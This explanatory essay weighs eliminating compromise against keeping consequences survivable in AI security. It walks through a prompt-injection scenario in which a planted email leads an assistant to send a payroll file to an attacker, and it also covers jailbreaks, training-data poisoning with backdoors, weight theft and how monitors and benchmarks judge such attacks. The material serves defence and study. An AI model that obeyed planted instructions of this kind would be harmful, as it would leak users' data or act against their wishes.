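# Whether AI security should aim to eliminate compromise or to keep its consequences survivable

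## What compromise, consequence and defence mean for an AI system

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems, and the data and machinery they can access, from deliberate attack. Its practitioners disagree about the goal. Some want to make compromise, or at least whole types of attack, impossible. Others expect some attacks to succeed and want to limit the harm to what the system's owner can bear. The two groups often mean different things by "compromise" and "defence", and part of their disagreement is about what those words mean.

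A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on very large collections of writing sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending mail or running code. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail client, a file store or a browser. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent's basic loop, in which software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt.

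### How attackers get in

Compromise means that an attacker can influence part of a system in a way the owner never intended. That part may be the model, the agent's actions, the host system (the computers and accounts everything runs on) or the organisation that depends on them.

Prompt injection is the route to compromise specific to language models. An attacker puts text in material that a model reads, to make it act against the wishes of its user or developer. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach the model as one stream of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that nothing inside the model marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. An attacker therefore needs no access to the system, only a place to leave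 text where the agent will read it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past the restrictions on its output, usually its trained refusals. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "injection" for bringing the attacker's text into the model's context and "jailbreaking" for overcoming a barrier that would otherwise stop the model from acting on it. An attack may need both, but injection alone may be enough if the text asks for something the model routinely does for its user, such as forwarding a file.

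Attackers can also compromise a model before anyone uses it, by poisoning its training data. Developers gather much of that data from the web, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker might buy expired domains that a published dataset still links to and replace the pages. Poisoning can give the model a backdoor, so that a particular word or phrase makes it behave as the attacker chooses.

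Theft of the weights is a different kind of compromise because it leaves the running model unchanged. The attacker gets a full or partial copy, either by taking the file or by sending the model many queries and inferring the weights from its answers. With a full copy, the attacker can search at leisure for inputs that mislead the original, or train the refusals out of the copy. The last kind of compromise is an ordinary break-in to the host system through a stolen password or an unpatched server. An intruder there can rewrite the agent's instructions or use its credentials without having to deceive the model.

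### One malicious email

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant that can read their mail, open files on the shared drive and send messages. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's unread mail. One message, from outside the firm, looks like a note from an auditor and contains an instruction for any assistant that handles it to send the payroll file to a certain address. If every step of the attack succeeds, the following happens.

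1. The assistant reads the email in the course of the task.
2. The planted line misleads the model, which takes it for part of the job.
3. The model outputs a request to the mail tool: attach the payroll file, send it to this address.
4. The mail tool carries out the request and the file leaves the firm.
5. The attacker misuses the data, say by writing convincing fraudulent letters to the staff.
6. The firm notices.
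7. The firm recovers. It cuts off the assistant's access, warns the staff and repairs what it can.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a nearly identical hypothetical, with tax documents in place of the payroll. Researchers have also built a working attack of this general kind against Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports no known use of the attack against customers.

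Consequence is the harm that follows from a compromise, such as leaked data, lost money or damaged systems. Until the transfer, the firm has suffered a compromise of the model but hardly any consequence. The harm can also be an action the user didn't ask for. In a demonstration OpenAI describes in the same post, a planted email led an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

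Real attacks need not follow this order. In *Agents of Chaos*, a review of attacks on agents, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) divide an attack into six stages and stress that malicious text can take effect long after it is planted. The email might lead the assistant to save a note in its long-term memory, and the note might lead it to send out the payroll a month later, after someone has deleted the email. Brodt and colleagues describe seven stages, including spreading to other systems and taking further orders from the attacker, and warn that attackers skip or merge stages.

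### Where the defences act

Prevention acts on the first two stages. The firm can filter incoming mail, mark outside text as untrusted for the model, or choose a model whose developer trained it to ignore planted instructions.

Containment means limits set in advance on what a compromised component can reach or do. In the example, it applies after the misled model has requested the transfer but before the surrounding software carries it out. The simplest form is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that summarises mail, for instance, does not need access to the payroll. A reference monitor is a trusted component that checks every requested action against a policy before it is carried out. In the example, the policy might forbid sending attachments to unknown addresses. Information-flow control restricts how data can move according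 to labels on the data. The firm labels the payroll confidential and the outside email untrusted, and the software blocks any flow the labels forbid, such as confidential data leaving once untrusted text has entered the model's context.

All of these depend on a trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's security guarantees to hold. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses agents in which a planner fixes the list of tool calls before the model reads any untrusted text, and a monitor allows or denies each call. The trusted computing base includes the planner and monitor but not the language model, because the paper's guarantees hold even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

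Detection and response can begin at any stage. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal it early. An alarm raised after the transfer is too late to stop it and can only limit the misuse. Recovery comes last. Truong-Le and colleagues divide it into correcting the system, for example by cleaning poisoned memory or replacing the agent, and dealing with the aftermath, for example by revoking credentials and notifying the people affected.

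Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen defences are in place. Its size depends heavily on the assumed attacker. An adaptive attacker, unlike a fixed list of old attacks, knows the defence and revises the attack until it works. To quantify this risk, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or attack scenarios in which the attacker gets the intended result. The rate can differ greatly depending on which of the two is counted. If someone sends ten different emails to each of a hundred simulated offices, and exactly one email works in each office, the rate is 10% by attempt and 100% by scenario.

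### Three things that "compromise" can name

The phrase "the intended result" does not specify where to look for a compromise. The payroll email can end in several ways, and whether a compromise has occurred depends on that choice.

| How the attack ends | Model misled | Forbidden action by the agent | Loss to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarises the email and ignores the planted line | No | No | No |
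| The model requests the transfer and the monitor refuses it | Yes | No | No |
| The file goes out, but in encrypted form, and the attacker cannot open it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The file goes out and the attacker uses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker steals a password and copies the file without involving the assistant | No | No | Yes, if the attacker uses it |

If the monitor refuses the transfer, two engineers can read the same log and reach different conclusions. One finds a compromise, because a stranger's text steered the model and only a rule about addresses stopped the payroll from being sent out. The other finds a defence that worked. Both have the facts right, but the first is describing the model and the second is describing the agent's actions. A finance director who asks only what the morning cost would be talking about the organisation. *The Future of AI Defense Isn't Preventing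 Compromise. It's Surviving It*, a newsletter essay from Controlled Agency, makes the same complaint about "defend", which it says means different things to an application-security engineer, a machine-learning researcher and the person who runs compliance.

NIST's glossary entry for *compromise* gathers differing definitions from several government documents. Some require that unauthorised people obtained, changed or used sensitive information, or may have done so through a breach of the security policy. One document defines the verb as merely reducing the trust associated with a system. By that definition, the firm's assistant is compromised as soon as someone discovers that it follows strangers' instructions, even if no file has moved.

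Researchers who test agents assess compromise at different levels. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, a second model reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and the agent counts as compromised if its reasoning shows that it has adopted the attacker's goal. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's target actions, which the researchers verify by inspecting the state of the simulated environment afterwards. The refused payroll transfer would therefore be a success for the attacker by the first test and a failure by the second. Conversely, a tool call can send data out while the model's written answer looks innocent, so *Silent Egress* (2026) argues against judging attacks by that answer. The judge in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) labels an agent as having followed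 the injection if the attacker's payload reached the targeted tool, even if the agent's reasoning never mentions the planted text.

Dongol adds a subtler case, in which an assistant's owner has authorised it to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email orders the assistant to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and the model complies. The model was misled and the assistant exceeded its authorisation, but the attacker learnt only what a meeting request would have revealed. If the email also extracts a password-reset code, the attacker has learnt something that a meeting request would not have revealed. To define this difference, Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never follows untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can use injection to tell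 two values of the user's secrets apart, an attacker could also tell them apart when dealing with the reference agent. The definition covers only leaks, so it does not apply to the unwanted resignation letter.

Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws must also decide whether to reward evidence of a compromise alone or only of a compromise with harmful consequences. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which the company has since replaced, an attack that poisoned a model's training data to influence its output in a victim's session qualified only if that output then changed the victim's account or data, not if the model merely gave the answers the attacker wanted. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that the newer programme gives as an example an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door.

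### The two goals

Elimination is the goal of making compromise, or a whole type of compromise, impossible. It must cover every attack of that type, including those nobody has devised yet, so cutting an attack success rate from 10% to 1% is not elimination, though it may be well worth doing. The goal must also specify which part of the system it applies to. For example, someone may give up on building a model that no text can mislead but still hope to make it impossible for the agent to send the payroll outside the firm.

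Survivability is the goal of keeping a system's essential purpose intact, and its losses bearable, when some compromises succeed. NIST's glossary entry *designing for cyber resiliency and survivability* describes the capability to "prepare for, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" compromises. A related definition of resilience that NIST lists allows the system to run in a degraded state if it keeps its essential capabilities and recovers in a time that suits its mission. Anyone who adopts this goal also has to specify which functions are essential, how large a loss is bearable, and for whom. The firm may well survive the leak of its payroll, but an employee who loses her savings to one of the fraudulent letters might not find that loss bearable.

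A single measure can serve both goals, because what it eliminates can differ from what it contains. A monitor that reliably refuses the transfer eliminates one forbidden action and also contains a misled model. Controlled Agency argues for containment, but it raises the objection that containment is only prevention aimed at the harm instead of the manipulation, and it offers no complete answer.

Few people pursue only one of these goals. Microsoft (2025) lists preventive techniques, detection tools and "impact mitigation" side by side. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes training that leads the model to refuse most attacks, and a check on outgoing data for when an attack succeeds anyway. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection but still recommends ways of making it harder. A developer who hopes to eliminate it still has good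 reason to keep logs and backups in the meantime. People disagree mostly about what engineers should work on next, and about whether a system is fit to deploy while strangers can still mislead its model.

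## The case for eliminating compromise

The strongest claim made by supporters of elimination is that engineers can sometimes change a design so that a whole type of attack has nothing left to exploit, however clever or persistent the attackers are. Supporters can hold this view without believing that a defence can catch every attack. The argument for elimination in AI systems relies heavily on some clear successes of this kind in computer security.

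### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which the Air Force commissioned, found that the systems then on sale had serious flaws that any user able to write programs could exploit. Anderson treated a system as secure only if its protection was complete, and concluded that engineers have to design security in from the start.

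The study is best remembered for the reference monitor, for which Anderson set three requirements:

1. No attacker can tamper with the monitor.
2. The system calls the monitor every time, so there is no way round it.
3. The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Suppose the firm with the payroll assistant adds a rule that attachments may go only to addresses on a list. The rule fails the first requirement if the assistant can edit the list, since a planted email could get it to add an address. It fails the second if the assistant can send data by a route the rule doesn't cover, such as by opening a web link that contains the salaries. And if the rule takes fifty thousand lines of code, nobody can say with much confidence whether it meets the other two requirements.

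A language model makes a poor reference monitor by this standard. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a monitor which correctly denies access 99% of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1%, and that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy. They compare this with the "no-execute" bit, a hardware feature that programmers can build on because it always stops the processor from running anything stored in memory marked as data.

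### Proof instead of testing

Testing can reveal flaws but rarely rules them out, because there are too many possible inputs. A file of a hundred bytes can take more than 10^240 forms. Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that covers every input. Someone writes down in logic what the program should do (the specification) and what each instruction in the programming language means, then proves that the program can do only what the specification allows. A second program, called a proof checker, checks every step of the proof.

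The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart and controls what each can access. It has about 8,700 lines of C. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that seL4's machine-checked proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. The original 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code were correct. Within those assumptions, the proof rules out whole types of attack on the kernel. For example, no input can make it overflow a buffer.

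This result matters to both goals. If an intruder takes over one program on a machine running seL4, the kernel still limits what that program can reach. Eliminating flaws in the kernel therefore makes containment reliable for everything that runs on top of it.

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort behind this proof at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C. Other projects also succeeded, including CompCert, a C compiler that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists as one of the first large pieces of verified software. But proof took too much work to be feasible for a web browser or a mail client, and most of the industry's progress came from design changes that required less effort.

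### SQL injection and memory errors

Websites commonly keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. In the 1990s and 2000s, many of them built each query by inserting the visitor's input directly into a command. To search for a name, for example, a site might place whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks. If the visitor typed a quotation mark, the name ended there, and the database treated the rest of the text as part of the command. An attacker could therefore read or change the whole database through a search box.

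Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The site sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the site supplies the visitor's text. That text can fill the blank but can't alter the structure, so the defence works against new attack strings as well as old ones, and nobody has to recognise malicious input. David C says that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches and then better defaults.

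SQL injection is now rare, but it still occurs. In 2023 criminals used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from thousands of organisations. Parameterised queries eliminate the flaw wherever developers use them, but a single hand-built query is enough to bring it back. The defaults mattered so much because, once the standard tools produced safe queries automatically, developers had to go out of their way to write an unsafe one.

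Memory errors are a harder case because so many existing programs contain them. Programs in C and C++ manage their own memory, and a mistake can let them write past the end of a buffer or use memory they have already released. Attackers use such mistakes to take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent these errors, partly by rejecting unsafe code before it runs and partly by checking memory accesses while the program runs.

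Google has the longest public record of results from using memory-safe languages at scale. In 2019, memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system. By 2024 the share was 24%, and *Rust in Android* (November 2025) reported that it had fallen below 20% for the first time. Google wrote most new code in memory-safe languages and did not rewrite the old code, since recently written code tends to hold most of the flaws. In about five million lines of Rust, it had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which it fixed before release, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++.

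The comparison somewhat favors Rust, because attackers and researchers have had many more years to search the C code, but that could hardly explain a gap of several thousand times. The near miss also shows that elimination still depends on people here, since Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections they mark as unsafe, and people have to maintain the boundary around those sections. The language does nothing about the other 80% of Android's vulnerabilities. *The zero-days are numbered*, a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, makes the same point about Rust and adds that Mozilla can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

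### Secure by design

Makers may be able to remove whole types of flaw, but many products still ship with them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) addressed this problem in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), which it published with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from several other countries. The document argues that makers should take responsibility for their customers' security. A maker can remove a flaw once, in the source code, whereas each customer can only install patches, adjust settings and watch for intruders separately.

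The recommendations based on this record are for makers to use memory-safe languages and parameterised queries, ship products with safe settings already on, and publish the underlying cause of each vulnerability so that customers can see whether the same type keeps coming back. In March 2024, after the MOVEit thefts, CISA and the FBI issued an alert urging company executives to order a review of their companies' code for SQL injection flaws. The agencies complained that the remedy had been available for about twenty years.

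CISA's argument is partly about fairness (who should bear the harm from a breach) and partly about engineering. Survivability can become an excuse, because a maker that tells customers to assume they will be breached has less reason to fix flaws it knows how to fix. But the same document also recommends containment, by designing systems so that the failure of one control does not bring down the whole system.

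### How AI has changed the case for ordinary software

Until recently, even well-funded security teams did not expect to eliminate vulnerabilities from a program as big as a browser. Mozilla describes its old aim as making attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Defenders were at a disadvantage because they had to find every flaw, while an attacker needed just one and could spend months of skilled work finding it.

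AI has made that search much easier. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more vulnerabilities in a single release, Firefox 150. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* breaks these down into 180 of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

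A few months earlier, such reports had been mostly a nuisance. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says they often looked plausible but were wrong, and took almost no effort to produce but a lot of time to check. PPC Land attributes the change largely to software that lets the model run code. The model has to reproduce each suspected flaw, and the software discards any that fail this test before a person sees them.

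Mozilla concluded that the defects are finite, "and we are entering a world where we can finally ..." It reasoned that the model found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and that engineers designed Firefox in modules so that people could reason about it. But the number of defects is finite only for a fixed program, and Firefox changes every few weeks. Mozilla itself warns that code written with AI may outgrow human comprehension, and that flaws could then multiply as fast as anyone finds them.

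A later release, Firefox 159 in October 2026, still carried 167 security fixes, according to Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. It is hard to tell whether the drop from 271 means that the stock of flaws is running out, because Mozilla has changed how it counts them. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that the team now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds internally, where it used to group them, and they caution against judging security by such counts.

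Removing a whole type of flaw is a stronger kind of elimination than finding flaws one at a time, and the Firefox work also contains an example of it. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* notes that the models failed to get past some of the browser's older protections, such as "frozen prototypes", a change that stops scripts from altering built-in objects that other code relies on. Mozilla's engineers had made that change before these models existed.

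Attackers have the same tools. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that AI is shortening the time between a patch's release and a working attack on unpatched copies, and that Mozilla has seen signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 can do this. A patch shows where the flaw was. If attackers can turn that into a working attack within hours, anyone who updates a week late is exposed. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal verification company Galois, concludes that security should depend on proof rather than on a race to patch.

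AI has also reduced the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why language models suit this work even though they tend to make things up. If a model writes a wrong proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. As in Anderson's design, only a small component needs to be trusted, in this case the checker.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published the largest test of this idea so far. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* argues that the standard defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs, and describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are shared code that other programs build on, so a flaw in one can affect thousands of products.

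The method began with existing tests. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs "fuzz tests" on open-source code. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks whether any of them cause a crash. Each test therefore implies a modest specification, that no input should crash the program. Anthropic turned that into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size, and Claude wrote the proofs, which a checker called Rocq verified. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports roughly 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files.

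EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and OpenNET between them set out the limits:

| The proofs cover | The proofs do not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs built from the 123 libraries | Parts of the libraries that those programs never reach |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks | Wrong results that cause no crash |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
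| Single-threaded programs that include all their own code | Programs that run several threads or load other code as they run |
| Compiled code for RISC-V chips, within a model of Linux | Faulty hardware, or a Linux that differs from the model |

These limits are not equally serious. Few people need to open a 64 MB XML file. The choice of chip matters more because most servers use the x86 design, but others are working on this. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. Proofs about compiled code also have the advantage that, unlike the original seL4 proof, they don't require anyone to trust the compiler.

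Only the restriction to crashes bears on the larger argument. A library could pass all of these proofs and still give a stranger someone else's file, because doing so need not cause a crash. Proofs of richer properties exist. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messaging app down to machine instructions in November 2026. But somebody had to state what those protections were, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

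### Why not settle for survivability?

A reader might grant all this and still think it wiser to plan for failure. Supporters of elimination give three reasons for resisting that.

Attackers can retry with little effort. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 500 the chance is above 99%. An attacker who adapts should do even better. This is an argument against any defence that works only most of the time, and it is why Christodorescu and colleagues want deterministic checks around the model. It isn't an argument against containment as such, because a monitor that enforces a fixed rule applies it the same way on the five-hundredth attempt as on the first.

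Some harms are permanent. If a thief steals a firm's payroll data through its AI assistant, the firm can shut off the assistant and change its passwords, but it can't make the data secret again. When recovery is impossible, surviving a compromise can only mean accepting the loss.

Tolerated flaws accumulate. In an update on Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos Preview to defend important software, Anthropic reported on a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that it had found 23,019 vulnerabilities, 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587, or 90.6%. If the rest were confirmed at the same rate, the projects contained around 5,600 serious flaws.

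Most of the maintainers presumably didn't know about these flaws and so hadn't chosen to live with them, but the industry did tolerate a way of writing software that kept producing them. The backlog also weakens the layers that survivability depends on. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process meant to contain an attacker who has taken over the page. Mozilla says that attackers try to escape by combining a flaw in the page-drawing code with another in the sandbox. The more flaws are left unfixed, the easier it is to find two that work together.

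### The objection about specifications

All these successes depend on a precise statement of what must never happen. The database must not treat a value as a command, and the program must not write outside its memory. Critics of elimination reply that no such statement exists for most of what people want from software, or for nearly everything they want from an AI assistant.

The difficulty already arises in ordinary programs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break unwritten rules about how software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for, so a proof that a program never crashes would miss them. A system can also be flawed even when a component within it is perfect. Runtime Verification, where Tolmach and Klaus work, analysed the theft of $292 million from the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO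 in April 2026. It found that every audited component on the blockchain had behaved as specified, and that the attackers had got in through the systems around them.

A specification can also be wrong in ways that the checker can't detect. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark problem in which an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false statement into formal logic: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The tool declared x to be a natural number without flagging it. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the tool's version had a valid proof that did nothing to support the original statement. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would have people stop saying "formally verified software" and instead state which properties of a program they have proved. He is optimistic about proof for components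 like databases and pessimistic about the layers closest to the user, where there is often no single notion of correct behaviour.

A language model that reads email and carries out requests in plain English is about as close to the user as software gets. Parameterised queries work because SQL's grammar separates commands from values. Prompts have no such grammar, and David C doubts that models will ever get an equivalent fix. Forbidding the model to follow instructions it comes across would not help either, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents often have to follow them, for instance when they read a tool's documentation in order to use it. Whether training can still make a model impossible to manipulate is a separate question, but at present nobody can state the property that one would have to prove.

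Proponents reply that most of an AI system is ordinary software outside the model, such as the mail tool, the file store, the monitor and the operating system, and that one can state precisely what these programs must not do. "No attachment leaves for an address that is not on this list" is such a specification. It doesn't refer to what the model believes or intends, and it can hold even when an attacker fully controls the model. The libraries these programs use can be specified in the same way. If the assistant opens a malicious attachment with a library that can crash, the attacker may be able to take over the machine without deceiving the model, and proofs like those for the 123 libraries rule out that kind of attack.

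There is some evidence that such boundaries hold under attack. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the proved code showed no memory errors. The exercise found two bugs, but *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) notes that both lay outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that the library needs to run.

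The reply works best for rules that stay fixed, but an agent's proper permissions often change. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent that a developer tells to comment on one issue in a project tracker. The agent should be able to write in that comment box and touch nothing else, but nobody knows that until the developer types the request. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context may already contain a stranger's text. Some program has to turn each English request into a precise policy. If a language model does this, it is back in the trusted computing base, and proving that the monitor enforces the policy perfectly won't help if the policy is wrong.

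## The case for keeping consequences survivable

People who favour survivability expect every system to contain errors, whether in the policy, the monitor, the model or a setting chosen by an administrator. They try to decide in advance how much harm such an error can do. Security engineers were already discussing this idea in the mid-1970s, a few years after Anderson described the reference monitor, and often the same people wanted both to eliminate compromise and to keep its consequences survivable.

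### A padlock on a flimsy cabinet

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder reported a suggestion that a mechanism which reliably records a compromise could replace more elaborate mechanisms that prevent one. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, so the next person to use it will know. Knowing about a compromise is sometimes nearly as good as preventing it. An army that knows the enemy has read its battle plan can make the stolen plan worthless by drawing up another.

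Owners can limit the harm from a theft by making what was stolen useless. This works for a plan, a password or an encryption key, but not for a payroll file.

Saltzer and Schroeder had a different doubt about recording compromises. They wrote that computer systems rarely used the method because an intruder usually does no physical damage and a clever one can undo the records of the break-in. Anyone who relies on recording a compromise of the files must therefore still prevent a compromise of the log, by keeping it somewhere the intruder can't reach.

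Their broader argument for limiting damage began with the difficulty of proving a system secure. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, someone has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat. In every penetration exercise they knew of on general-purpose systems, users had written programs that gave them unauthorised access to information. Since "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", they recommended eight design principles that tend to reduce both the number of flaws and their seriousness.

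Least privilege is the principle most concerned with how serious a failure is. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and they compared its boundaries to firewalls. Under another principle, fail-safe defaults, designers list what the system permits and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon reports, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. But two of the other principles, keeping the mechanism small and checking every access, closely resemble Anderson's requirements for a monitor that nobody can defeat, so Saltzer and Schroeder evidently saw no need to choose between preventing compromise and limiting its damage.

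### Fulfilling the mission

In 1997 researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defined a survivable system as one that can fulfil its mission, in good time, despite attacks, failures or accidents. They held that no amount of security can guarantee that attackers will stay out of a networked system. A survivable system needs three capabilities: resistance to attacks, recognition of attacks and their effects, and recovery of its services. Resistance is ordinary prevention, so even the founding definition of survivability included some prevention.

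The definition puts attacks and accidents together because a hospital that can't open its records has much the same problem whether the cause is a criminal or a burst pipe. It also makes survival depend on how someone describes the mission. The firm with the payroll assistant can go on trading after the file leaks, so on a careless reading of the definition nothing important has happened. Unless the mission already includes keeping staff records confidential, the analysis will miss the loss.

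Around 2000, DARPA, the US military's research agency, was funding work on a more technical version called intrusion tolerance. The researchers borrowed from fault tolerance, the practice of building reliable machines from parts that sometimes break. A standard method is to run a service on several servers and compare their answers.

Suppose there are *n* servers and an attacker controls up to *f* of them. Those *f* may not answer, so the system can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies. But the missing replies might be from uncompromised servers that are slow, in which case *f* of the replies received are from compromised servers and may be false. The other *n* − 2*f* replies must outnumber these, so *n* has to be at least 3*f* + 1. A system of four servers can therefore tolerate one compromised server, and a system of seven can tolerate two.

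This helps only if the servers are compromised independently. Suppose each has a 5% chance of compromise in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least two of the four are compromised is about 1.4%, compared with 5% for a single server. If all four run the same program with the same flaw, whoever breaks into one can break into the rest, and the probability is again 5%. Critics of intrusion tolerance have repeatedly questioned the independence assumption. The method also doesn't protect secrets. If each server holds a full copy of the payroll, an attacker needs only one of them, and the chance that at least one is compromised is about 18.5%.

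Taking a vote among several copies of a language model has the same problem, because an email that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others.

Some of these researchers also described attacks by their effect on a service instead of by the technique used. A designer can plan for "the shop displays altered prices" without knowing which flaw the attacker will use, so the plan also covers flaws that nobody has found yet. Later arguments about AI use the same idea.

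### Assume breach and zero trust

Microsoft dates its "assume breach" strategy to 2009. The idea reached a wider public in December 2010, while WikiLeaks was publishing secret US diplomatic cables. Debora Plunkett, who ran the part of the National Security Agency that protects national security networks, told a security forum that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", Fox News reported. Mike McConnell, a former head of the agency then at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, told the same forum that an outside inspection had found no major computer system that an adversary hadn't penetrated. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, thought the agency's assumption was hardly new, since good security had always had several layers and allowed for breaches. Stronger defenses around the network wouldn't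 have stopped the leak, because the cables came from Chelsea Manning, an intelligence analyst who already had access to them.

Assuming breach can lead to work quite different from cutting permissions. Microsoft describes the approach as treating applications, services, identities and networks, both internal and external, as insecure and already compromised. Most of what its *Red Teaming* (2014) announced was practice at detection and response. A full-time "Red Team" attacks the company's live cloud systems, but not its customers' data, without warning the engineers. A "Blue Team" tries to detect and evict it without knowing whether the intruder is a colleague or a criminal, and the two teams compare notes afterwards.

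Such exercises test whether the company can notice a breach and recover from it. They do less to limit what an intruder can reach in the meantime, although the Red Team looks for flaws in the barriers between customers. Microsoft later added a "Green Team" to fix high-risk, systemic security problems in its Azure cloud, which suggests that practising the response to a breach is no substitute for removing its cause.

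Zero trust is closer to containment. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guide to the subject, traces it through a US defence project called "black core" and the work of the Jericho Forum in 2004 to John Kindervag of the research company Forrester, who coined the term. All of this work was a reaction against networks with a strong outer wall but few defences inside, where an intruder who got past the wall could move about freely.

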